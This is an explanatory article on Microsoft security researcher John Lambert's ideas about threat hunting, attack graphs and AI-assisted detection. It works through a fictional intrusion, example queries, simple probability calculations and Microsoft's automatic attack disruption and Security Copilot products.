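# John Lambert on AI in threat detection and hunting, and Microsoft Security Copilot

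## Who Lambert is and how he says intruders are found

John Lambert is a computer security specialist at Microsoft who founded the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), which tracks state-backed and criminal hackers. He argues that defenders who combine very large stores of security data with knowledge of their attackers and with AI can take back an advantage that intruders have long held. He bases this argument on a method of finding intruders that analysts can slowly carry out by hand.

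Lambert writes in *Changing the physics of cyber defense*, an essay Microsoft dates to 9 December 2025, that he founded MSTIC about ten years earlier, when attackers began following Microsoft's customers into its cloud services. His *Defender Mindset* (2015) contains the line "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." He became head of Microsoft Security Research in September 2022 and later a Security Fellow. Microsoft also made him one of its deputy chief information security officers, who share responsibility for the company's own security. His area is the "Threat Landscape", according to SecurityWeek's *Management & Strategy* coverage. The byline of the December 2025 essay gives his most recent title as Chief Technology Officer, Corporate Vice President and Security Fellow, but does not name the division he is chief technology officer of.

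### One intrusion, from signal to eviction

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's alerts and responds to attacks. The fictional case below illustrates its work and is loosely based on a campaign that Patil, Sangwa and colleagues (2026) described in *Impersonating IT support*. In that campaign, intruders posed as support staff on Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat program, and gained remote access to employees' computers. They installed an implant, a program that keeps the intruder's access open, and used legitimate tools to move through the network.

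At 9:40 on a Tuesday morning, an accounts clerk at a manufacturer with 3,000 employees gets a Teams message from an outsider who calls himself "IT Help Desk". He warns her about a fault in her mailbox and asks her to start a remote-support session, which she does at 9:52. Six minutes later he opens a command window on her laptop and downloads his implant, which contacts a server on the internet. By 11:20 he is using her account to sign in to a file server she has never visited. There he finds the password of a service account, which belongs to a piece of software (here the backup system) rather than a person. At 1:30 p.m. he uses that account to sign in to a second server.

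Each of these steps produces signals, which are single recorded events such as a sign-in or a program starting. Everything else that happens in the company that day also produces signals, including many millions of harmless ones. At 9:59 a detection rule matches a short sequence in which a remote-support program opens a command window and the window downloads software. The match raises an alert, a notice that something looks suspicious. At 11:21 a statistical model of which servers each account normally uses raises a second alert. Both alerts concern the same clerk, so the security software groups them into an incident, a set of alerts that probably belong to one attack.

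The incident joins forty others in a queue. An analyst has to triage them, which means deciding which are real and which need attention first. She can't tell from the alerts alone whether this one is real, because a genuine help desk also opens remote sessions and downloads software. She calls the help desk, learns that nobody there has a ticket for the clerk, and at two o'clock moves the incident to the top of the queue.

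So far she has only reacted to what the software flagged. Threat hunting means searching logs for intruders who haven't triggered an alert. She begins by looking up the outside sender in the Teams log. He wrote to eleven other employees that morning. Two of them also started a session, and one of their laptops raised no alert because its monitoring software had stopped working after an update.

The responders evict the intruder last. They disconnect every affected laptop, end his open sessions, change the passwords he could have learned, remove the implant and block the sender. They try to do all this at once, because an intruder who sees one account close will know someone is looking for him and can switch to another.

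### Traces, pivots and closure

In *BlueHat Oct 23 Day 1 Keynote*, given at Microsoft's conference for security researchers, Lambert (2023) set out how a hunt like this one should proceed. One theme of the keynote is why defenders need logs to track what an attacker does. This fits the forensic principle that every contact leaves a trace, which textbooks usually credit to the French criminologist Edmond Locard. On a computer network the trace is a log entry, and the defender's first job is to know which action leaves which entry.

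Records that engineers keep for other purposes sometimes contain signs of an attack. Globes' *How threat intelligence became key to Microsoft's computer security*, a newspaper profile of Lambert, opens with the crash reports that Windows and Office users send to Microsoft when a program fails. For years the company used them to fix bugs. But a failed attack can also cause a crash. Code that exploits a software flaw often has to change a program's memory very precisely, and when it misses, the program may crash and leave evidence of the attempt in the report.

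For the fictional intrusion, a map from actions to traces would look like this:

| What the intruder does | Trace in the logs | What a hunter can search for next |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to the clerk on Teams | Chat log: the sender's address | Everyone else he wrote to |
| Runs the implant | Laptop and network logs: the file's fingerprint, the server's address | Every machine that holds the file or contacted the server |
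| Signs in to the file server | Sign-in log: account, time, machine of origin | Every other sign-in by that account |
| Uses the service account | Sign-in log: a backup account arriving from a clerk's laptop | Everything else the account touched |

The right-hand column contains what hunters call pivots. A pivot is a detail from one trace that the hunter searches for to find the next, often in a different log. Pivots matter because each log misses some activity. The analyst found three laptops through the Teams log. When she searched the network log for the address of the implant's server, she found four. The fourth belonged to an engineer whom the intruder had telephoned, so a search of Teams would not have found him.

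Lambert calls for "hunting until closure", the systematic investigation of one attacker action after another to learn more of what the attacker did. One can picture the procedure as a list of leads. The hunter searches on each lead, adds anything new to the list and crosses the lead off. The hunt reaches closure when the list is empty. In the fictional case, the four laptops lead to five accounts, and the accounts lead to two servers. On one server the hunter finds a scheduled task that restarts the implant every night. She searches every other machine for the same task and finds nothing, and no leads remain. If the team had stopped after cleaning the clerk's laptop, the intruder would still have had the engineer's laptop, the service account and the nightly task.

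A hunt can close too early if the logs are incomplete, though, because a machine that records nothing looks the same as one where nothing happened. The analyst found the unmonitored laptop only because its owner appeared in a second, independent log. A hunt can also fail to close if the clues are too common. If the implant's server shares an internet address with thousands of ordinary websites, a search for that address will fill the list with unaffected machines, so somebody has to judge which details are distinctive enough to pivot on.

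In the keynote, Lambert also urged defenders to look for attackers and their traces outside their own networks. Intruders rent servers and register accounts before they attack, and they often reuse them against several victims. Knowledge of who particular attackers are, how they work and what traces they leave is called threat intelligence. It lets the second victim start with clues that the first had to find.

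It also lets defenders search backwards in time, which Lambert calls "time travel breach detection." A team searches historical logs for what it has just learned about an attacker, to find break-ins that nobody noticed at the time. A detection rule based on the same clue would catch only the attacker's later break-ins.

The SolarWinds breach, which the keynote also discussed, illustrates the need. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had planted a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program. Customers had been installing those updates since the spring. New rules could detect whether the hackers were active that week, but customers more urgently needed to know what had happened in the months before, and a company that kept its logs for ninety days could see back only to September. Even with a complete archive, a hunter has to match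 the date as well as the internet address, because addresses change hands. The address that an intruder rents in October may have belonged to an unrelated business in June.

### Bottlenecks

Attackers can vary some of their steps almost without limit. The man who called himself "IT Help Desk" could have sent an email or posed as a supplier, and he can alter his implant slightly for each victim so that its fingerprint never repeats. A rule that looks for the exact wording or file will miss him next time. But to use the file server as the clerk, he has to present her credentials, or a token that stands in for them, to a system that checks them, and that system can log the event however he got the password. Lambert calls steps that an attacker can carry out in only a few ways "bottlenecks", and he recommends detecting attackers there. One good detection at a bottleneck covers many attacks, including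 some nobody has seen yet.

Other practitioners have reached much the same idea. In conference slides, Metcalf (2025), a specialist in Microsoft's directory systems at the security firm Trimarc, says that attackers can do an infinite number of things but have "a finite number of pathways", and tells defenders to configure detection around those pathways. He also rejects as false the old security proverb that defenders have to be right every time while attackers need to be right only once. He argues that an attacker outside the network needs only one success, but once inside has to avoid every mistake, because the defender needs to catch only one.

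This is somewhat too optimistic, because legitimate traffic goes through the same bottlenecks. Administrators sign in to servers throughout the day, and the intruders whom Patil and colleagues studied moved around using legitimate tools. Watching every sign-in ensures that the intruder's is recorded, but doesn't by itself distinguish it from the others. One remedy is to make normal traffic more regular. Lambert recommends that organizations force administrators to work from hardened machines that defenders have identified in advance, so that an administrator's sign-in from anywhere else stands out. Defenders also have to read alerts and act on them. In the fictional case, the first alert came nineteen minutes after the first message, but nobody acted on it for four hours.

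### Where the hours go

Much of the delay comes from joining logs that were not designed to be combined. Online services have many components, and Lambert observes that many of them keep their own logs, which leaves defenders with "a lot of siloed logs" from which to reconstruct the "red thread of activity". The clerk may appear in the chat log under her email address, on her laptop under a short user name and in the directory under a long string of digits. One system records local time and another Greenwich time. The analyst has to match these identifiers and times before she can say that the person who accepted the session at 9:52 is the person who signed in to the file server at 11:20.

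Then she has to write the queries. At Microsoft, Lambert notes, security data sits in databases that analysts search with Kusto Query Language. To find which machines contacted the implant's server during the past 180 days, and when each first did so, a hunter might write:

```
DeviceNetworkEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(180d)
| where RemoteIP == "203.0.113.7"
| summarize FirstSeen = min(Timestamp) by DeviceName
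```

The first line picks a table of network connections, the next two narrow it by date and address, and the last lists each machine with its earliest contact. An experienced hunter types this quickly, but a newcomer has to find out which table holds network connections, and that the column for an internet address is "RemoteIP" in this table and "IPAddress" in the table of cloud sign-ins. A wrong column name produces an error, but the wrong table may produce an empty result, which the newcomer could take to mean that no machine contacted the address.

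Leads also multiply. If each finding raises three new questions and each question takes fifteen minutes to answer, three rounds produce 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 questions. Answering them would take one person nearly ten hours, while the fictional intruder needed less than four to reach his second server. Several analysts can share the questions, but then each has to keep up with what the others have found.

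Some of what they need is not in the logs. When Microsoft announced new products at its Ignite conference in 2026, it wrote on its *threat protection* blog that the information behind these decisions is spread across research reports, vulnerability data, indicators (known traces of an attacker, such as a server's address), incidents and an organization's own records. Microsoft was selling a solution to this problem, but its description agrees with Lambert's account of the work. The company also sells Security Copilot, which is built on language models (AI models that can answer questions, summarize and write code), for several of these tasks. In his December 2025 essay, Lambert mentions "some very good AI" but names no AI product.

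Well before that essay, Lambert had proposed a way to save some of this labor without AI. *"GitHubification" of Infosec, Ring Privacy, Ransomware Economics*, from the newsletter tl;dr sec, quotes a paper in which he asked defenders to share their expertise in forms that others can run. They would start from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. For each technique, somebody would write a detection rule in Sigma, a format that can be converted for many log-search products. When a rule matched something, the analyst would open a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines explanations, working code and results, and rerun an expert's investigation on her own data. Lambert wrote that this would "encapsulate expertise" and make the notebook's publisher "a virtual team member".

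For the fictional manufacturer, a notebook on fake help desks might have run the Teams and server searches within minutes of the first alert. But it would have run only the searches its author had thought of. Someone had carelessly left the backup account's password on that particular file server, and the analyst would still have had to notice it and write the next query herself to follow it to the second server.

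## How signals and threat intelligence train automatic detection

Unlike an expert's notebook, a trained model can recognize attacks that differ somewhat from the examples it learned from, and Lambert wants threat intelligence to supply the examples. Lambert (2023), in *Security is Only as Good as Your Threat Intelligence*, describes findings about attackers as "labels and training data for AI models", and condenses the argument into one line: "What TI can find, AI can help scale." (TI is threat intelligence.)

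The argument starts with competition among cloud providers, which has made it much cheaper to store and search data. Companies can therefore afford more detailed sensors on their devices, accounts and applications. The extra signals give analysts more places to find a known attacker's traces. Analysts can follow only a few intrusions by hand, but a model can apply what they learned to every customer's signals at once.

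### From a finding to a trained model

A label is the right answer attached to an example. When the hunt at the fictional manufacturer ended, the analyst had a list of four laptops, five accounts and two servers, with the hours when the intruder used each. To turn this into training data, someone labels the signals from those machines and hours "attack" and a large sample of signals from other machines "harmless".

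Engineers then describe each example in numbers. One might be 1 if a remote-support program opened a command window and 0 if not. Another might count the servers that an account visited for the first time that day. A simple model, known as logistic regression, combines them like this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here p is the estimated probability of an attack, each x is one of the numbers, each w is the weight the model gives it, and b sets how likely an attack is when every x is zero. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The computer compares each p with the label (1 for attack, 0 for harmless), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A feature that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere gets a large weight. Larger models stack many such calculations, which is how an analyst's "intuition and experience" becomes what Lambert calls "millions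 of parameters".

The engineers test the model on attacks they kept out of the training data, preferably later ones. They measure precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the model flags. Then they choose how high p must be before the model raises an alert. A higher threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. Once the model is running, analysts' verdicts on its alerts can become new labels.

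A model's ability to detect intruders depends heavily on which numbers the engineers supply. If they supply only the address of the implant's server, the model will catch only intruders who use that server again. It has some chance of catching the next intruder who poses as a help desk if the data also shows a remote-support session followed by a download.

### Ransomware at three levels

Lambert's example is human-operated ransomware, in which intruders move through a network by hand before they encrypt its files and demand payment. He says defenders can find such an attack "at the beginning of escalation" by combining three kinds of input: unusual activity over time across the organization, a graph of activity across devices, and behavior on a single device together with known traces of attackers. Microsoft's *Improving AI-based defenses to disrupt human-operated ransomware* (2022), published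 ten months before the essay, describes a system of this kind in Defender for Endpoint, the company's protection software for laptops and servers. The system produces a risk score at each of these three levels.

The software tracks the number of alerts across an organization over time and looks for a spike. A spike can have an innocent cause, such as a faulty update that sets off the same rule on every machine, so a second model checks whether the alerts in the spike look like ransomware. If they do, the software searches for the files and accounts responsible.

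Some attacks produce too little suspicious activity for that. At the network level, the software draws a graph in which each point is a device with suspicious activity and each link is a suspicious connection between two devices. Since administrators make such connections too, the software looks for suspicious programs that started while the connection was open. In the fictional case, the clerk's laptop and the two servers might each have a score too low for an alert, but the software can score all three together because they are linked. This graph covers only recent activity, so it is much narrower than the attack graphs of accounts and permissions that Lambert also recommends.

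At the device level, detection has to account for intruders who split an attack into separate steps. For example, an intruder opens a command window and writes a file to the Startup folder, whose contents Windows runs when the user next signs in. After a restart, the file runs under Windows Explorer, which has no recorded connection to the command window. Neither step looks suspicious enough on its own to raise an alert. The software therefore watches for changes such as new startup files and traces what runs later back to the program that made the change.

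Microsoft reported that the system caught one attack after the intruders had encrypted files on 3.9% of an organization's devices. Microsoft chose this single example, and at an organization with 3,000 devices, 3.9% would still mean 117 damaged machines. The protections at that time triggered only as encryption began, and by then the intruders had usually been inside for a while. Lambert's "early warning system" was therefore partly a goal, and Microsoft said it was working on earlier triggers.

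### How weak clues add up

Lambert says AI can turn "low confidence signals" into that warning. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose intruders control one device in 10,000, and three clues appear at these rates:

| Clue | Compromised devices that show it | Clean devices that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote-support program opens a command window | 40% | 2% | 20 |
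| A second security product reports unusual commands | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| The account signs in to a server it has never visited | 50% | 1% | 50 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, and it measures how strongly a clue points to an intruder. If the clues are independent among compromised devices and also among clean ones, their ratios multiply:

odds of compromise = (1 / 9,999) × 20 × 30 × 50 ≈ 3

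Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. The strongest clue alone leaves the probability at only about 0.5%.

Now suppose that on clean devices the second product reports unusual commands exactly when a remote-support program opens a command window, and that on compromised devices it always reports them when such a window opens. Its report then adds no information to the first clue, so its ratio of 30 is left out of the calculation. The odds fall to (1 / 9,999) × 20 × 50, or about 1 to 10, and the probability to about 9%. A system that wrongly treated the clues as independent would still show 75%.

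Real detection systems run this risk constantly, because one action often produces entries in several logs and alerts from several products. It also affects the three levels of the ransomware system, since an alert on one laptop can count toward both the organization's spike and the laptop's own score. Training on labeled cases can reduce the problem if they include enough attacks, because the model can learn not to give full weight to both features when two always occur together.

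In the same example, requiring high confidence means missing most of the compromised devices. Of 10 million devices, 1,000 would be compromised, and if the clues are independent, only 12% of those (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5) would show all three. A rule that requires all three clues would flag those 120 devices and about 40 clean ones, and would miss the other 880 compromised devices.

### From alerts to automatic disruption

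*Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) urged researchers to move from detecting attacks to disrupting them, and said that using machine learning to do this raised many open questions. One modest answer from Microsoft was a model that predicts whether a device is at risk and, if so, makes the device's antivirus block suspicious files more readily.

In November 2022 Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident and acts on it without waiting for an analyst. By October 2023 it could contain a user by cutting off a compromised account's access to every device in the organization. Microsoft said that during an attack on a medical research laboratory that August, the software shut out intruders who had reached a database server, begun to extract passwords and were targeting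 55 other devices.

Citing internal data, Microsoft reported that the feature had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption and had spared more than 6,500 devices since August 2023. The 6,500 figure includes devices attacked by "red teams for hire", testers whom organizations pay to attack them. The 91% figure may not measure recall, because Microsoft does not explain whether it counts attacks that its software never noticed.

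Containing an account does little against malicious code already running on a laptop, so in 2026 Microsoft added device isolation, which cuts the machine off from the network. Microsoft says the software isolates a device only when its confidence passes a threshold "maintained at 99% precision". In the invented example, that would take odds of 99 to 1, 33 times the odds that the three clues provide. Microsoft gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell how many attacks fall below the threshold.

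Microsoft's demonstration case is QNET, a direct-selling company. According to CyberExperts' *128 seconds to disruption* (2026), Defender detected malicious activity on a workstation at 9:23:20 and finished isolating the machine at 9:25:28. The 128 seconds run from the first detection. Microsoft's account says in one place that the user opened the malicious file between 8:30 and 9:22, and in another at about 9:23:20, so the intruder may have had anywhere from two minutes to nearly an hour before the isolation. CyberExperts also writes that the attack's second stage never arrived, but Microsoft's timeline shows it running at 9:23:20. The isolation seems to have prevented any later steps.

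Acting this fast matters because attackers have become faster. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly survey of a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, shows how quickly criminals who break in pass their access to another group. The median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. At the fictional manufacturer, the first alert waited four hours for an analyst.

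### False alarms

A precision of 99% means one isolation in a hundred cuts off a healthy machine. Microsoft reduces the damage by isolating only workstations, for a limited time, and by letting staff release them. But an attacker may be able to provoke a false alarm. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the new function to disable all of an organization's user accounts.

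More errors are acceptable in alerts that a person reads before anyone acts. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) gives results for a detection agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about an intruder's first entry, when little other evidence is available. Harmless work by administrators was among the main causes of false alarms, as one would expect from the traffic at Lambert's bottlenecks.

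In a sidebar conversation in Lambert's essay, Jessica Payne describes a remedy that needs no AI. She calls prevention "detection's guardian because it quiets the network" and says that some organizations saw 70% fewer incidents after they turned on attack surface reduction rules, Windows settings that block behavior malware often relies on. In the invented example, if stricter settings halved the rate at which clean devices show each clue, the number of clean devices showing all three would fall from about 40 to 5. The 120 compromised devices would still show all three, so precision would rise from 75% to 96% with no change to the model.

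### Attackers without labels

Training on threat intelligence works best against attackers that someone has already studied. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 attackers, including over 160 state-linked groups and over 50 ransomware gangs, according to its own copy of the essay *Security is only as good as your threat intelligence*. In slides on its 2024 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft counted 1,500. Some of the increase may come from a change in counting. But any group that was active before Microsoft found it left signals that nobody had labeled as an attack.

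Missing labels leave gaps and can also mislead the model. If engineers put a machine in the "harmless" sample while an undiscovered intruder controls it, the model learns to treat the intruder's behavior as normal. Labels also go out of date. Microsoft (2026) puts the median time between a software flaw's discovery in the wild and its weaponization at under 24 hours, so attackers can be using a new method of entry before analysts have any confirmed cases to train on.

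Anomaly detection, which Lambert includes at the organization level, partly avoids this because it compares activity with what is normal and needs no example of the attack. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, recommends more of it in *M-Trends 2026* because attackers change servers quickly and run custom code that exists only in memory. Anomaly detection can't help where there are no signals. Kutscher describes spies who install a back door called BRICKSTORM on network equipment such as routers, which usually can't run monitoring software. By Mandiant's count, these intrusions lasted 393 days on average.

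### What trillions of signals show

Lambert's essay sets its models to work on "our 65 trillion signals", meaning the number Microsoft processed each day. The company's figure was 43 trillion in 2022 and 65 trillion in 2023, and Microsoft raised it to 78 trillion in 2024. It passed 100 trillion in 2025. Microsoft (2026) gives more than 165 trillion in its latest Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. That is two and a half times the number in Lambert's essay, or about 1.9 billion signals a second. (On its 2023 report page, Microsoft converted 65 trillion a day into "over 750 billion" a second, which is a thousand times too many.)

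Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* (2025) took the 2025 total to suggest "a dramatic escalation in AI-driven attacks". The total can't support that. Most signals record harmless events, and their number grows whenever Microsoft gains customers, adds sensors or logs in more detail. Other daily figures that Microsoft (2025) published, set beside those in the 2026 report, moved quite differently:

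| Daily figure | 2025 report | 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security signals | over 100 trillion | over 165 trillion | about +65% |
| New malware files blocked | 4.5 million | 4.7 million | +4% |
| Identity risk detections | 38 million | 31 million | −18% |
| Emails screened | 5 billion | 5.2 billion | +4% |

The count shows that Microsoft sees a great deal, which helps when an attacker uses the same server against customers in different countries. It doesn't show how many signals are labeled, and Lambert says the labels make the data useful for training. People have to investigate intrusions to produce labels, so the number of labels has probably grown more slowly than the number of signals. In the 2026 report, Microsoft says the value comes from connecting signals with threat intelligence and context, rather than from "any single signal or control".

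### Twenty days

Lambert cites dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices, as evidence that threat intelligence works. He says the median is now 20 days, whereas attackers once "could lurk undetected for months", but he names no source. Dwell time has fallen over the long term. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a secondhand digest of Mandiant's survey, gives a median of 146 days for 2015. The newest survey gives 14 days for 2025, lower than Lambert's figure but up from 11 the year before.

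Ransomware probably explains part of the fall in dwell time, because extortionists, unlike spies, have to reveal themselves to get paid. The attackers informed the victim in 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. Dwell time ends when the ransom note arrives, often soon after the break-in, even if the defenders noticed nothing.

Suppose five spies stay hidden for 40, 60, 90, 120 and 200 days. The median is 90 days. Adding four ransomware attacks that each become obvious after five days lowers the median to 40, even though nobody caught a spy any sooner.

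Mandiant attributes the recent rise in median dwell time largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days. If a change in the mix of attackers can raise the median, such a change could also have helped to lower it.

The share of intrusions that organizations discovered themselves is better evidence for Lambert. It rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. Ransom notes can't account for this improvement in detection, but Mandiant does not separate AI's contribution from that of better logs or more staff. The survey also covers only break-ins that somebody eventually found and asked Mandiant to investigate, so its dwell times exclude intruders who are still hidden.

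## Attack graphs and the claim that defenders can regain the advantage

The fictional intruder got from the file server to a second server using a password that someone had left on the first. Lambert's best-known idea is that defenders overlook such connections because they keep their machines and accounts in lists, while intruders look for ways to get from one to the next. He explains it in an essay on a Microsoft blog, *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, whose full title adds that attackers will keep winning until this changes.

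The earliest dated reader comments under Microsoft's copy of the essay are from 26 April 2015. One reader commenting that week remembered the line from a tweet Lambert had posted more than a year earlier. *The Dangers Of Linear Thinking*, a 2016 response from the security company Rapid7, also dates the essay to 2015.

The points in an attack graph are machines and accounts, and a link from one to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second. Lambert's example begins with a terminal server, a machine that hundreds of employees sign in to remotely. An intruder who controls it can wait there and collect their credentials. Two of those employees administer workstations where the intruder can steal the credentials of two more people, who administer the company's most valuable system. That gives the intruder two paths to the system, each four links long. Lambert concludes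 that every machine and account on these paths needs as much protection as the system itself. A list sorted by business value would rank the terminal server far below that system.

### A network of six points

The smallest useful example has six points: a laptop whose user has fallen for a phishing email, a help-desk account, a server, a service account, a database and a printer. The printer has no links. The others form a chain:

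laptop → help-desk account → server → service account → database

The laptop leads to the help-desk account because a technician used that account to sign in to the laptop remotely and fix something. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, his September 2026 article for MalwareTech, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, calls this a common point of failure. After certain kinds of remote sign-in, Windows keeps a scrambled form of the technician's password in memory, which many systems accept in place of the password. The help-desk account has administrator rights on the server, the server stores the service account's password, and the service account can read the database.

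The laptop's blast radius is everything an intruder could reach from it. A defender can find it by following the links from the laptop until no new point appears, much as a hunter follows leads until closure. The search finds four of the other five points. Mathematicians call the result the closure, and defenders "need to think about the closure", according to a 2015 reply to readers that was evidently Lambert's.

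The table gives the blast radius of each point, first as the network stands and then after the company removes one permission.

| Starting point | Network as it stands | Help-desk account loses its rights on the server | Service account loses its rights on the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Help-desk account | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Server | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Service account | 1 | 1 | 0 |
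| Database | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Printer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Either change stops an intruder on the laptop from reaching the database. Removing the help desk's rights does more to contain intruders in general, but someone who breaks into the server directly can still read the database. The company has to decide whether it is more worried about intruders spreading or about a direct break-in to the server.

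It also has to keep the server running, and the help desk probably had those rights for a reason. One of Lambert's remedies is "just-in-time" administration, which grants a right only while someone needs it. If the help desk needs access to the server for one hour a week, the link exists for 0.6% of the week.

The calculation is only as accurate as the map. Lambert points out that a person who uses the same password in two unrelated parts of a network creates a link between them that no record of permissions will contain. His list of dependencies also includes print servers, which send driver software to the computers that use them. If the company added a print server that sends drivers to the laptop, an intruder who controlled the server could reach five points.

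### The algebras of defense

In *Changing the physics of cyber defense*, the December 2025 essay, Lambert extends the argument from how defenders think to how they store data. Most security data sits in tables. A table of links can answer whether the laptop reaches the database, but a conventional search has to join the table to itself for each further step, and the analyst doesn't know in advance how many steps there are. A graph makes the question easy to ask. Lambert says Microsoft is working on adding two more representations, anomalies and vectors over time, and he calls the four together the "algebras of defense". An algebra, loosely, is a set of objects and the operations one can perform on them. Each representation suits a different kind of question:

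| Representation | A question it answers well |
|---|---|
| Tables | Which machines contacted this address in the past 180 days? |
| Graphs | Can an intruder get from this laptop to the database? |
| Anomalies | Is it unusual for this account to visit nine servers in a morning? |
| Vectors over time | Which accounts are changing in the way a stolen account changed last month? |

Lambert doesn't define "vectors over time", so the last question reflects one plausible reading. A vector is a list of numbers. Suppose we describe an account's day by the number of servers it visited and the gigabytes it copied, and a normal day is (2, 1). One account moves to (10, 1) and another to (2, 9). Both are eight units from normal, so they get the same simple anomaly score. But the first account seems to be exploring, while the second is copying data. If a known intruder explored on Monday and copied on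 Tuesday, an analyst can look for other accounts that changed in the same order.

Lambert expects AI to use all four, each as a new way to detect what is abnormal. He compares this to "the same intuitions that human experts use", but in a space of many more dimensions. A model can weigh hundreds of measurements at once, compared with a handful for a person.

This is reasonable, but adding dimensions also makes normal accounts look unusual more often. If there are 100 independent measurements and each looks unusual on 1% of normal days, a normal account will look unusual in at least one respect on 63% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The model needs a way to identify which oddities matter, and the graph could help, because an odd sign-in is more urgent on an account that can reach the database. Lambert reports no experiment that compares AI with and without these representations, so his case for combining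 them rests on experience.

### From a saying to a product

Microsoft built the graph part into Security Exposure Management, software that maps a customer's devices, accounts and cloud resources. Unlike the device graph that Microsoft uses to detect ransomware, this one includes connections that nobody has used yet. On a company blog, andreykarpovsky (2024), in *Microsoft Security Exposure Management graph*, quoted Lambert's saying and introduced the two tables that hold the map. One lists the points. The other lists the links, with labels such as "has permissions to" and "can authenticate as". An analyst can turn them into a graph and search it:

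```
ExposureGraphEdges
| make-graph SourceNodeId --> TargetNodeId with ExposureGraphNodes on NodeId
| graph-match (s)-[e*1..4]->(t)
    where s.NodeName == "laptop-17" and t.NodeName == "customer-db"
    project Start = s.NodeName, Links = e.EdgeLabel, End = t.NodeName
```

The third line limits the search to paths of one to four links. The path from laptop to database in the six-point network has four links, so a limit of three would exclude it.

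Microsoft keeps its graph in two tables, which supports an objection from one of the essay's first readers that lists can represent graphs. What matters is whether anyone records the links and follows them. Another reader had found that mapping a whole network took too much work, and that merging parts of the map to reduce the work led back to a list. He thought the method was very helpful when limited to servers and administrators. Software that collects the links automatically answers part of his objection.

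Microsoft (2024) put the saying at the top of its announcement when it made Exposure Management generally available in November 2024. It said customers were using the product in more than 70,000 tenants, which are customers' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud. That number doesn't measure how many customers removed a dangerous link. Lambert told the technology site VentureBeat (*Ignite 2024*, 2024) that the aim was to give defenders "a complete map of their environment", and added, "May the best attack graph win". "Complete" is too strong, given the reused passwords he had himself warned about.

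By 2026 the product also let customers evaluate "what-if" scenarios before making a change, according to Microsoft's *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape*. This feature resembles the comparison in the six-point table.

While Exposure Management mostly describes what an intruder could do, Microsoft's Sentinel service stores and searches security logs of what people and programs have done. CRN's *Microsoft’s Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks* reports that Microsoft expanded Sentinel in September 2025 to connect security tools more closely and speed up the use of AI agents. The additions included the Sentinel graph, which shows an analyst investigating a compromised account what else that account could reach.

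### Where lists are enough

In a July 2022 talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Jasmine Henry asked whether the saying is always true. Henry worked for JupiterOne, which sells graph-based software for tracking computer assets, and used data from 1,300 organizations to look for cases where lists are enough. *Boston events recap* (Lee, 2022) reports that about 93% of assets were four to six links from the public internet, that defenders deleted an average of 67% of attack paths each month, and that the median unresolved security finding was about 384 days old.

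The distances support using graphs, because a list of internet-facing machines would omit nearly everything an intruder eventually wants. The deletions are harder to interpret. Lee describes an analysis of 880 million attack paths, but JupiterOne's *A Tacky Graph and Listless Defenders*, the paper that followed, counts 880 million "triplets", each only two points and the link between them. Of those, 329 million, or 37%, were deleted links. The 67% may be an average in which a small company counts as much as a large one. Many deletions probably had nothing to do with security, because companies constantly create and discard cloud machines. Still, if links disappear at anything like this rate, last quarter's network diagram is of little use, which supports Lambert's advice to "manage from reality".

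By the time of the paper, the data covered 2,285 organizations, and JupiterOne concluded that both methods are useful. In *Preliminary research on attack surface reveals use cases*, Hartland (2022) names multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides the password) and database encryption as basics that greatly reduce what attackers can exploit. A team can check both from a list, one account or database at a time. But Hartland adds that defenders can't discover some attack paths without knowing how their assets relate. JupiterOne had a commercial interest in that conclusion, although the six-point network shows why it must be true in some cases.

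Defenders can do more with lists than the saying suggests. One dependency in Lambert's 2015 essay is an administrator password that many machines share. If 3,000 machines share one and accept remote sign-ins with it, each machine leads to the other 2,999, which makes nearly nine million links. Windows has a feature that gives every machine its own administrator password. A team can remove all these links without drawing a graph, by working down its inventory and turning the feature on everywhere.

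Graphs are more useful for permissions that a company can't simply abolish, such as the help desk's rights on a server. JupiterOne also found that the paths to critical assets were often less varied than the paths to other assets, and that critical assets were no better connected (Hartland, 2022, *Attack surface and attack paths research*). If only a few paths lead to the database, the search may produce a short list of permissions to remove. None of this research compared break-ins at organizations that do and don't use graphs, so it can't show whether defenders who rely on lists lose.

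### Reasons to expect an advantage

Lambert thinks graphs alone would put defenders on "more even footing" with attackers, and he wants defenders to "retake the advantage". His oldest reason for thinking they can is that defenders can have full information about their own network, while an intruder has to study it piece by piece. Hutchins, who disagrees with much of the industry about AI, also believes defenders have a "home field advantage" once an intruder is inside.

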